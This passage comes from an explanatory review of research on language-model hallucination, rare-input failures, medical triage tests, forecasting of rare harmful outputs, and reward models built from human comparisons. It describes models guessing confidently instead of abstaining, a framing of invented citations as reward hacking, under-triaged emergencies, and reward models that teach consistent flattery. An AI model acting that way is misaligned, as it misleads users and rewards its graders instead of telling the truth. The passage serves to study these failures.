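The theory also explains invented citations poorly. Kalai and Vempala observed that authors publish to be noticed, so most articles and books turn up repeatedly on CVs, institutional pages and publication indexes. The singleton rate for references should therefore be low, and there is no statistical need for a model to invent them. Yet fake references are among the most notorious hallucinations. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) is a revised version of the 2025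 paper and appeared in *Nature*. It suggests that the cause may be a poor model, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. That is plausible, but it means the singleton bound does not explain one of the most damaging kinds of hallucination.

### Testing the prediction

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the link between singletons and hallucination in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. "Monofact" is the 2024 paper's word for a fact that appears once.

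The first experiments used bigram models, which choose each item based only on the previous one. Each model was trained on 10,000 film records listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

This supports the direction of the prediction more than it supports the formula. When every fact appears once, the bound requires a hallucination rate of at least 100% minus the miscalibration, so a rate of 50% is possible only if miscalibration is around 50 points or more. Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration rose with the share of single-occurrence facts, but they used the bound as a guide and didn't strictly check it. Some of the errors probably also occurred because the models were crude. A bigram model can combine a film's true director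 with another film's year, and models that used more of the preceding text hallucinated less.

They then took four small neural networks from around 2019, two T5 and two GPT-2, and trained them further on 10,000 invented biographies. The models again hallucinated less when fewer facts appeared only once. They also deliberately miscalibrated the models by repeating some examples. For the smallest T5 model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucination by roughly 40%. Its accuracy on direct questions held steady, but would have continued to improve a little without the repetition.

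That result fits the theory, because the bound allows fewer errors when δ is larger. It only partly held for GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots. Late repetition increased GPT-2's hallucinations, and early repetition reduced them by only 8–10%. The published version, from February 2026, lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, evidently Kalai and Vempala. They were well qualified to check the use of their theorem, but a reader may want confirmation from someone with less at stake. No one has yet run the same test on a frontier model with a known singleton rate, and outsiders couldn't without access to the training data.

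### Why grading rewards a guess

Developers train base models further and could use that training to teach them to admit ignorance instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary grading discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns none. Guessing therefore scores better on average whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

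A model that guesses 1,000 birthdays at random will get about three right and 997 wrong. If a benchmark counts only correct answers, that model will still rank above one that declined every question. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

They propose choosing a confidence target, *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer, while abstaining scores zero. The average score for answering is then *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*). Multiplying by 1 − *t* and cancelling leaves *p* − *t*, so answering scores better than abstaining on average only when *p* is greater than *t*. The table shows how the right choice changes with *t* for a model that is 80% sure.

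| Confidence target *t* | Penalty for an error | Average score for answering at 80% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 | Abstain |

The first version of the paper gives a penalty of 2 for *t* = 0.75, which doesn't follow from its formula. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile above about 67% confidence. The *Nature* version gives the correct penalty of 3.

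School examinations have long penalized wrong answers. The newer proposal is to state the penalty in the question, and to do this in the mainstream benchmarks that developers compete on, because separate tests of hallucination attract less attention. Stating the penalty lets one model do well under every scoring rule by adjusting how readily it abstains. When the penalty is hidden, a cautious model wins under some rules and a bold one under others, and nothing in the question indicates which rule applies. Kalai and colleagues tested the proposal on four frontier models, using a technique that makes a model abstain when two of its answers disagree. The technique lowered accuracy under ordinary grading. With the rule stated, a variant that never abstains when errors carry no penalty improved scores at every penalty level.

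The mathematics of scoring is hard to dispute, but it shows only which behaviour earns the most points, not that benchmarks made any particular model guess. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language account of the paper, acknowledges that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. Their influence is indirect, because developers choose data, training methods and models partly by their scores. That is a reasonable description of a competitive industry, but it is a claim about how developers behave and would need its own evidence.

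*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes a more direct way that training leads models to guess. When reinforcement learning rewards only correct final answers, declining never earns a reward, while a lucky guess sometimes does. Training therefore favours always answering, even when a question has no answer. As evidence, the paper cites Kirichenko and colleagues (2025), who found that training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average across the two pairs of models they compared. The paper also states that its account would be refuted if a single change in training fixed this problem and two related ones together without offering an option to abstain.

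*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) raises the problem of separating two reasons a model may invent an answer: it can't retrieve the fact, or training has rewarded it for never abstaining. Kalai and colleagues name both causes but don't measure them separately. The 2026 paper proposes comparing questions about obscure but real works with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but what counts as an honest response differs. This comparison could show whether better grading would help much with citations, or whether the model simply needs a database.

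Changing the benchmarks might also leave another incentive to guess in place. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) cites experiments from 2024 in which many users preferred confident falsehoods to an open admission of ignorance. If graders share that preference, human feedback will reward guessing regardless of the benchmarks. Users also don't normally say how confident they want a model to be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that a mistake about the load limit of a lift matters much more than a mistake about an acronym. Even a model that follows a stated confidence target perfectly must still work out which target suits an ordinary question.

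### Is hallucination inevitable?

In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) claim to prove that every model must give some wrong answers. One of their arguments uses diagonalization, a method the mathematician Georg Cantor used to show that some infinities are larger than others. They list every possible model and every possible question, then define the correct answers so that model 1 is wrong on question 1, model 2 is wrong on question 2, and so on down the list.

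This "truth" is constructed for the proof. Nobody has shown that the questions people actually ask have answers arranged in this way, and one error in an endless list of questions could be harmless. The proof also defines any output other than the designated answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know." A further theorem is meant to show that each model makes infinitely many errors. In its printed proof, the model for question *k* is given by the formula *k* mod (*k* + 1), which always equals *k*, so each model comes up only once. A list that returned to every model infinitely often would repair the proof, but the theorem would still give no error rate.

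Mohsin and colleagues also appeal to the halting problem. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. A model that must answer yes or no to all such questions will therefore make infinitely many mistakes. This is correct, and it applies to any computer system. Their third argument is that a finite model can't store an unlimited number of unrelated facts. That is also correct, but a model can decline to answer questions about facts it hasn't stored.

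Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a system that used a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. They hold that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models". Kalai and Vempala had said much the same in 2024, although the word "must" in their paper's title has probably misled many people who read only the title.

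The singleton bound is consistent with this, because abstaining increases a model's δ. Suppose that real text answers 90% of the questions in some set and responds "I don't know" to the other 10%. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, and its δ of 0.9 cancels the bound. It no longer imitates its training text, but it isn't miscalibrated in the everyday sense, which compares a model's confidence with its accuracy. Because δ instead compares the model's output with real text, an assistant can be well calibrated in the everyday sense and still have a large δ.

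Searching for information can also help with rare facts, because a birthday that appeared once in the training text, or never, may be on a page that the model reads before answering. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for errors about a text the model has been given, since the system could check each answer against the text and discard those that don't match. But search can't find a birthday that nobody has published, and when search fails, ordinary grading still rewards a guess.

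A model that abstains to avoid errors may leave answerable questions unanswered, which Imamura expresses as a limit on coverage. Suppose a program should say "yes" to every statement that the axioms of arithmetic can prove and "no" to every statement they can refute, and may abstain on the rest. If the program always finishes, it must answer some of the provable or refutable statements wrongly or abstain on them. Imamura points out that this is a worst-case result about formal questions and doesn't estimate how often any real model hallucinates. In some areas, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, a program can answer every question correctly, though it doesn't follow that a chatbot would.

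Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, conclude that a model can't avoid hallucination merely by giving up calibration. It must also give up "innovation", the probability that it produces a statement absent from its training data. A model can avoid hallucinating by only repeating true training text, but one that says new things almost certainly hallucinates. Under the basic assumptions of the 2024 paper, the lower bound on hallucination fades as the training data grows, which left some hope that enough data would solve the problem. Das and Srivastava derive a bound that doesn't fade, so more data alone can't remove hallucination from a model that innovates.

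Their result assumes, as the 2024 paper did, that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true given the training data. Since only a tiny share of possible statements are true, almost any new statement the model makes would then be false. The assumption is reasonable for birthdays, but it rules out correct answers reached by reasoning, such as when a model that has learned to add totals two numbers it has never seen together. The result also concerns a model that generates statements without being asked a question. It is therefore a strong reason to distrust new, arbitrary details such as dates and names, but a weak reason to distrust everything a model says that wasn't in its training data.

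A separate line of theory, "generation in the limit", reaches a more hopeful result from different assumptions. A learner sees an endless series of valid examples from an unknown language and must produce new valid ones without being told when it is wrong. Panigrahi and Wei (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, recall that for any countable collection of possible languages, some method makes only finitely many errors. This doesn't contradict the singleton bound, which concerns a calibrated model trained on a fixed amount of text. The learner in the limit can see any number of examples before its errors stop, and it doesn't have to match how often each statement occurs.

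The learner also doesn't have to produce everything that is valid. The best general guarantee on breadth, a measure of how much of the language the learner covers, is one half. Panigrahi and Wei studied learners that may keep making errors forever at a limited rate. They found that, among some larger, uncountable collections of languages, more become learnable when the allowed rate is higher. Kalai and colleagues cite related proofs that, for many classes of language, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce some valid ones.

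## Experiments: rare inputs and failures too rare to observe

The singleton bound concerns facts that appear exactly once in the training text. Many facts people ask about appear in dozens or thousands of documents, and the bound doesn't predict how accuracy changes across that range. Researchers can measure this by collecting questions about facts of varying rarity and counting the wrong answers. But some failures are so rare that a test of ordinary size probably won't contain any, so researchers need statistical methods to estimate how often they will happen.

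### Facts found in few documents

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) searched models' training text to find out how often it contained the facts tested by two large collections of questions. They called a document relevant to a question if it mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer. For the question of where Dante was born, a relevant document mentioned both Dante and Florence. Their software took about three weeks on a 128-core computer to identify the people, places and things named in 2.1 terabytes of text.

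Models answered far more accurately when their training text contained more relevant documents. BLOOM, one of the largest open models of the time, correctly answered about 25% of trivia questions that had about ten relevant documents in its training text, and more than 55% of those that had about 10,000. These counts overstate how many documents were useful. In a sample of 300 questions, each paired with one relevant document, only a third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, so a fact with ten relevant documents may have had only about three useful ones.

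Kandpal and colleagues checked whether questions about obscure things are simply harder by looking at human accuracy, which was highest on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. However, the people had the necessary text in front of them, so their accuracy shows only that the rare questions weren't harder to understand. The answers may still be harder to remember.

A second experiment tested the cause more directly. Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, chose 100 questions from each band of rarity, deleted every document relevant to those questions and trained a new model on the remaining text. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It barely changed on those that originally had few, because the first model already answered them poorly. Losing about 30% of the training text made the new model slightly worse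 in general, but this overall decline could hardly explain the large drop.

This is good evidence that the documents cause the accuracy, but the experiment only tested removing every document about a fact. Nobody cut 10,000 documents to ten to see whether accuracy fell by the expected amount, so the evidence for a gradual decline between those points is still only correlational.

Accuracy on rare facts rose slowly with model size, in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of parameters. By extending the line, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy. That is nearly six million times the 176 billion in the largest version, too far beyond the data to be a reliable forecast, but it did suggest that developers would need something other than size. More text of the same sort wouldn't help much either, because the training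 collections they compared, although gathered independently, mostly had the same common facts and the same rare ones.

Search worked better. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer, accuracy rose most on rare facts. The models then answered questions about rare facts slightly better than questions about common ones, as people did. Supplying three paragraphs from a simple keyword search also removed the models' particular weakness on rare facts, though the search engine had a mild form of the same problem because it was a little worse at finding those facts.

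*Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) applies the same remedy to the training text. One AI agent looks for training documents related to the question, another checks whether they are relevant, and a third uses the relevant document to answer. The paper reports that this considerably reduces the weakness on rare facts, and that training documents help more than outside sources. Users of commercial models can't apply this method because they have no access to the training text.

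A model given the right document can still answer incorrectly if the document contains unexpected information. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) changed values in database tables to contradict common knowledge and measured how far accuracy fell compared with the original tables. GPT-5.4-Mini, a small OpenAI model, lost no accuracy on questions that required reading a single cell. On questions that required combining tables or longer reasoning, it lost 10 points at the middle level of difficulty and 19 at the highest. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, lost 1.6 points on single-cell questions and 20 at the middle level.

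Stronger models also lost performance, but less of it. The altered tables are artificial, but real documents also contain surprising facts, such as an unusual dose or a company that has just moved its headquarters. Search therefore seems to have removed most of the penalty for rare facts that a model can read off a page, but more of the penalty remains when the model must reason from a fact that conflicts with what it learned in training.

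### Improbable answers

Rarity also affects tasks that require no knowledge of facts. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, so with a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Anyone who knows the procedure can decode any message, whether or not the result makes sense. In *Embers of autoregression* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a probable sentence, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", but only 13% when it was an improbable one, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

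They explain the difference with Bayes' rule. The probability of an answer given the coded message is proportional to the product of two numbers:

P(answer | code) ∝ P(code | answer) × P(answer)

The first number measures how well the answer fits the code, and the second measures how probable the answer is as a piece of text. For a perfect decoder, only one answer fits, so the second number doesn't matter. A language model's estimate of the fit is never fully certain. Suppose it gives the correct word a fit of 0.6 and a wrong word 0.4, but the wrong word is ten times as likely in that sentence. The products are in the ratio 0.6 to 4, so the model chooses the wrong word. GPT-4 made errors of this kind, such as writing "changed" where the correct answer said that people's names "were chanted for security reasons".

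The frequency of the task mattered too. Puzzle forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, so it appears online over 100 times as often as a shift of 12. GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages with each of the three most common shifts and fewer than 3% with any other. The common and rare shifts are equally difficult to decode, so difficulty doesn't explain the gap in accuracy. OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-4's training text, so McCoy and colleagues estimated how common the shifts were from a public collection of web pages, but the difference in frequency is too large for that to matter much.

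GPT-4 is now an old model, and it answered these questions without working through them step by step. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. It decoded 92% of the most probable messages and 47% of the least probable. It was about as accurate on the least probable messages as GPT-4 was on the most probable, but the gap between its best and worst results was 45 percentage points, compared with 38 for GPT-4. The gap clearly hadn't closed, though it may not have grown, because the two papers may have grouped the sentences slightly differently.

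The gap between common and rare tasks shrank with o1-preview. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters, a much rarer task, with 99.9%. It used far more tokens on the rare version, which suggests that version was still harder for it. When McCoy and colleagues made a sorting test more difficult by choosing words that all began with the letter *i*, the model was substantially better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. A model can therefore score almost perfectly on both the common and rare versions of a task and still do worse on the rare version when the task is made harder.

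Models that can run code may avoid the cipher problem, because a decoding program works the same way whether or not the decoded sentence makes sense. For newer models, researchers have looked for tasks that code alone doesn't solve. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave five models 80 problems to solve in obscure programming languages. Each model had the language's documentation, and a solution counted only if it passed all six tests. In Python, the best models solved every problem. The table shows the best score in each language across the five models and five methods. Some methods let the model correct its program up to five times.

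| Language | Projects tagged on GitHub | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

The models included GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These results are much more recent than those for o1-preview, though OpenAI and Google have both released stronger models since. Worked examples added only 0.8 points on average.

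The inventors of these obscure languages made them awkward on purpose, so the test can't show how much of the drop from 100% to 11.2% is due to rarity. A Whitespace program consists entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and a Shakespeare program reads like the dialogue of a play. Sharma and Chopra largely attribute the drop to rarity, but they also describe the exotic syntax as the more important of the two reasons the test is hard. The scores among the five languages don't follow rarity either. Befunge-98 has about a twenty-fourth as many projects as Brainfuck, yet the best model solved nine problems in it and only five in Brainfuck. The test does show that success in Python doesn't carry over to these languages. The comparison of shifts of 12 and 13 is better designed to measure the effect of rarity, although the models in it are older.

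### When the unusual case is an emergency

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives the public guidance on health and on how urgently to see a doctor. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested its advice with 30 invented cases. They wrote each case in two versions, one with symptoms and history only and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They then varied the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether something such as a lack of insurance made it hard to get care. Each of the 60 descriptions had 16 variants, which gave 960 responses in total.

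The service had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to an emergency department immediately. Three physicians had set the correct levels beforehand. Of the 64 responses to clear emergencies, 33 (the 52% that news outlets reported) advised the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to hospital at once.

The figure comes from only two medical problems: a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The service rated the urgency of the asthma attack too low in 28 of 32 responses and that of the ketoacidosis too low in five of 32. In a further test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, it made no such mistake in 128 responses. Including those responses would lower the failure rate to 33 in 192, or about 17%. The percentage depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers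 chose, so it doesn't estimate how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general.

In one asthma case, the service's explanation described the patient's slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of inadequate breathing, but then discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the model recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how the illness is likely to develop.

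They also suggest that extreme cases may be under-represented in the training data. That is possible, but the service was also inaccurate at the other extreme, rating 65% of non-urgent cases too high. One of these was an ordinary viral sore throat, which can't be scarce in the training text. When there were no test results, the service rated it too high in 13 of 16 responses. A general tendency to choose the middle levels would explain both kinds of error, whatever its cause.

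An irrelevant detail could also change the outcome. One invented patient, aged 27, had thought about taking a lot of pills. The service showed a crisis-line banner in all 16 responses when the description contained only his symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results. Few people who tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts will also mention normal laboratory results, so a test based on typical messages might well have missed this failure.

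OpenAI's launch announcement said ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (quoted in Healthcare Brew's 2026 report on the study). This general disclaimer doesn't address the results. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that people will use the service to decide whether to go to hospital despite the disclaimer. That seems right, since OpenAI itself offers it as guidance on how urgently to seek care.

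A stronger challenge is that the test made the service choose a letter from A to D, forbade it to ask questions and told it to use only the information in the message. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tried different formats. They used other models because ChatGPT Health wasn't available in their region. They first wrote a new version of the asthma case and asked each model about it 25 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care every time when it could answer freely, but never when it had to choose a letter. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash showed almost the same pattern, while two Claude models recommended emergency care in both formats.

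That result suggested that the letters caused the errors, but a second experiment with the original 60 descriptions suggested the opposite. Six models rated the four emergency descriptions too low in 17% of responses with the original prompt and in 50% when they answered freely. All of the free answers that were too low told the patient to get care the same day, which the graders counted as the second-highest level. Many also told the patient to go to hospital if another sign appeared. Whether such an answer is a dangerous mistake depends on how quickly the patient acts on it, which a letter grade doesn't measure.

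Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that the 52% figure was not stable across models. They tested only one variant of each description, and ChatGPT Health got one of those four wrong, so they compare their 17% with a rate of one in four. All eight failures behind the 17% came from the asthma attack described by symptoms alone. Each of the six models answered that description twice, so at least four of them got it wrong at least once. ChatGPT Health had rated the same case too low in 15 of 16 variants. The overall percentage is unreliable, but the asthma case deserves attention because models from at least two companies had trouble with it, even if the format contributed.

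Two other tests cover more cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three newer models on respiratory questions. Among 50 high-risk questions, ChatGPT-5.5 rated four too low, Gemini 3.5 Flash eight and Grok 4.1 eleven. All three underrated high-risk questions at more than twice the rate of the other 100. Part of that difference is unavoidable, because a model cannot underrate a case that already belongs at the lowest level. With only 50 high-risk questions, the 8% rate for ChatGPT-5.5 is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 19%.

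*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) recorded 23 emergencies that chatbots rated too low, all with high confidence. The chatbots expressed high confidence in 95.6% of all their ratings, so about 22 of the 23 would have been confident even if confidence had nothing to do with accuracy. The result therefore doesn't show that chatbots are more confident when they are wrong, but their stated confidence gave no warning of these errors.

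In all of these tests, the researchers wrote the messages. Ramaswamy and colleagues consider this a lenient test, because real patients leave things out. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes another study in which a model gave accurate advice on its own but did much worse when real users supplied the information. Some users left out details or misunderstood the reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that a chatbot in ordinary use can ask for missing details, which these tests prevented. Tests with invented messages can't show whether real patients' omissions lower a chatbot's accuracy more than its follow-up questions raise it.

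### What a clean test leaves open

ChatGPT Health made no mistakes in 128 responses to textbook emergencies, but a system that occasionally fails could also get a perfect score in a limited number of trials.

The highest plausible rate is easy to calculate. Let *p* be the true chance of failure in one trial and *n* the number of independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that a clean result leaves reasonably open, set this equal to 5%:

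(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, the test would have had a more than 95% chance of producing at least one failure.

If a developer runs 10,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. At that rate, a billion uses would produce 300,000 failures. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't distinguish between these possibilities. To bring the bound down to one failure in a million uses, the developer would need three million trials without a failure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, note that people send language models billions of queries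 a day, so even a rate of one in a million would mean thousands of failures daily.

The approximation 3/*n* assumes that the trials are independent. If the 128 responses about textbook emergencies were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3/128, or about 2.3%. But they concern only four illnesses, and a model that handles one description of a stroke correctly will probably handle the other variants correctly too. If the variants added no information, there would be only four trials. The approximation doesn't work for such a small number, but the exact equation, (1 − *p*)⁴ = 0.05, gives a bound of 53%. The right upper bound is between 2.3% and 53%, depending on how much information the variants added, and the true failure rate could be anywhere below that bound, including zero. To lower the bound reliably, researchers would have to test more illnesses, since more variants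 of the same four would probably add little.

The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the grader notices every failure. Neither assumption is safe for language models, and a larger test doesn't make either safer.

### Forecasting the worst query

An ordinary safety test records only whether each answer was a failure. Researchers can learn more by measuring how close each query came to producing one. A model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce an acceptable answer one time and an unacceptable one the next. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, therefore measures each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it will show the unwanted behaviour.

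Most queries have an elicitation probability close to zero, and much of the danger comes from the few with the highest probabilities. As more people use a model, someone is more likely to send one of these few queries. Jones and colleagues try to predict the highest elicitation probability among, for example, 90,000 queries after testing only 900.

Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-100-years flood from 30 years of records. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel pattern. They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises. If the Gumbel pattern holds, the highest score among *n* queries rises linearly with the logarithm of *n*. They fit a line to the ten highest scores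 in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

To illustrate the forecast with invented numbers, suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If the scores follow a straight line, it falls by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. It would be 2.67 for 10,000 queries, a probability of about 0.2%, and 1.78 for 100,000 queries, a probability of about 1.7%. A developer who tested each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failure, but could use these probabilities to predict that the worst of 100,000 queries would fail about once in every 60 attempts.

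A model can also be risky even if no single query is especially dangerous. If 10,000 queries each have a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a failure, there is a 63% chance of at least one failure among them. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast this combined risk as well as the risk from the worst query.

They tested the method on two Claude models from 2024 and their base models, using between 100 and 1,000 queries to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The behaviour tested was giving out dangerous information about chemical and biological substances. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to predict the worst result among 90,000. A simpler method, which assumes that all the scores follow a bell curve, did worse and underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel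 method. Underestimates are more serious than overestimates because they encourage a developer to release an unsafe model.

Although 72% of the forecasts were off by less than one power of ten, the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, or a factor of about 3,000. A developer who makes a single forecast can't know which group it falls into.

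Some of this error is unavoidable, because the worst query among 90,000 and the ten queries that determine the line both depend partly on luck. The forecasts also assume that the test queries come from the same source as the queries in actual use, and the forecasts for misuse assume that people don't change their approach after a refusal. For most of the experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of a particular text or keyword instead of the probability of any harmful answer, which would have taken much more computation. These substitutes made it possible to check the forecasts on a large scale, but a method that accurately forecasts one fixed text may not accurately forecast harm.

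### Estimating small probabilities with fewer samples

Angell and colleagues try to reduce the number of real answers needed to measure rare failures. If a model gives a harmful answer to some query once in 10,000 attempts, 500 attempts have only about a 5% chance of producing even one. They use importance sampling, an established method for estimating the frequency of rare events. They sample from a modified copy of the model that produces harmful answers much more often, then correct the estimate for the modification.

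The correction gives each harmful answer a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. Suppose the copy gives harmful answers 20% of the time, and each of them is 2,000 times as likely under the copy as under the original. A sample of 500 will contain about 100 harmful answers, each with a weight of 1/2,000. The estimated probability for the original model is then 100 × (1/2,000) ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. In practice the weights vary, and the estimate is unreliable if a few very large weights dominate it. Angell and colleagues choose the copy to keep that variation small. They also make sure it can produce every answer the original can, since an answer the copy can't produce can't contribute to the estimate.

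They tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests from a standard collection, without trying to trick the models. As a reference, they first sampled 10,000 answers to each request and had another model judge whether any were harmful. When asked once, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 attempts, Llama had given at least one harmful response to 74.0% of them and Qwen to 63.9%. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Two models that look equally safe in an ordinary test can therefore differ when many people ask the same question.

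These figures are reliable only if the judge is extremely accurate. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of the requests would have at least one answer flagged as harmful in 10,000, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. Olmo's low figure is reassuring because it implies that the judge wrongly flagged no more than about one in 50,000 of Olmo's answers. The judge could still be less accurate on another model's answers, so it would be valuable for people to check the rare answers it flags.

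Importance sampling matched the reference estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could measure a probability of about one in 10,000 with 500 samples. It also worked for rates of hallucination and sycophancy. But a reference sample of 10,000 answers can't confirm an estimate much smaller than one in 10,000, because by the rule of three, a sample of that size with no harmful answers is compatible with any rate up to three in 10,000. The method can produce estimates of one in a million, but users have to trust the mathematics and the choice of the modified copy for those estimates.

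The method also requires modifying the model and reading the exact probabilities of its answers. Outside researchers can do that with open models, but for a commercial model such as Claude or GPT-6 Astra, they would normally need the developer's cooperation. Developers could apply the method to their own models before release.

Even an exact estimate for one request may not apply to a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. They combined their estimates with extreme value theory to predict the average and worst risks among requests they hadn't tested. Their method doesn't need the substitute measures that Jones and colleagues used, but the forecast still depends on the test set resembling what people will ask.

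Jones and colleagues had a model generate their queries, and Angell and colleagues took theirs from a benchmark, so neither group had a sample of real use. Experimenters can control how common a fact is in the training text and show that making it rarer causes errors, as Kandpal and colleagues did by deleting documents. But they can learn how many users will ask about that fact only from records of users' conversations.

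## Experiments and audits: dependence on human labels

Every error rate in the tests of rare inputs depended on someone's decision about which answers were right. Three physicians decided the correct urgency levels for the ChatGPT Health test, and even a question about Dante's birthplace needs an answer key. Developers need such decisions, or labels, both to train a model and to test it. Researchers have found mistakes in training labels, which can change how a model behaves, and in test labels, which change what people believe about it.

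### From comparisons to scores

A grader who compares two answers reports only which one she prefers, but reinforcement learning needs a number for every answer. Developers usually get the numbers from a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score, *r*, and assumes that graders' choices depend only on the difference between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)/β))

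*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses this version, in which β measures how noisy the graders are. When β is large, the graders split nearly evenly despite a big difference in quality.

Suppose 100 graders compare the two replies about the café plan, and 73 prefer the one that calls the plan exciting to the one that warns about the rent. Let β be 1. If the reward model gives both replies the same score, it predicts a 50:50 split. If it scores the flattering reply one point higher, it predicts that 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%, of graders will choose it. As in pretraining, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, which here is the grader's choice. Averaged over the 100 graders, the penalty is 0.69 with no gap, 0.58 with a gap of one point and 0.86 with a gap of three. Training therefore leads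 the reward model to score the flattering reply about one point higher.

The formula does not distinguish mistakes from differences in taste. The 27 dissenters might be the only graders who checked the rent. Liu argued in *The Importance of Human-Labeled Data in the Era of LLMs* (2023) for collecting several judgements and using the split as the label. If four of six reviewers call a message toxic, the label becomes "67% toxic".

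If graders prefer the flattering reply in many comparisons, the reward model will probably give extra points for flattery on other subjects too. Training a language model to maximise that score does not limit flattery to 73% of the time, because the flattering reply always scores higher when two replies are otherwise equally good. A modest majority among graders can therefore produce a model that flatters consistently.

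### Optimising too hard

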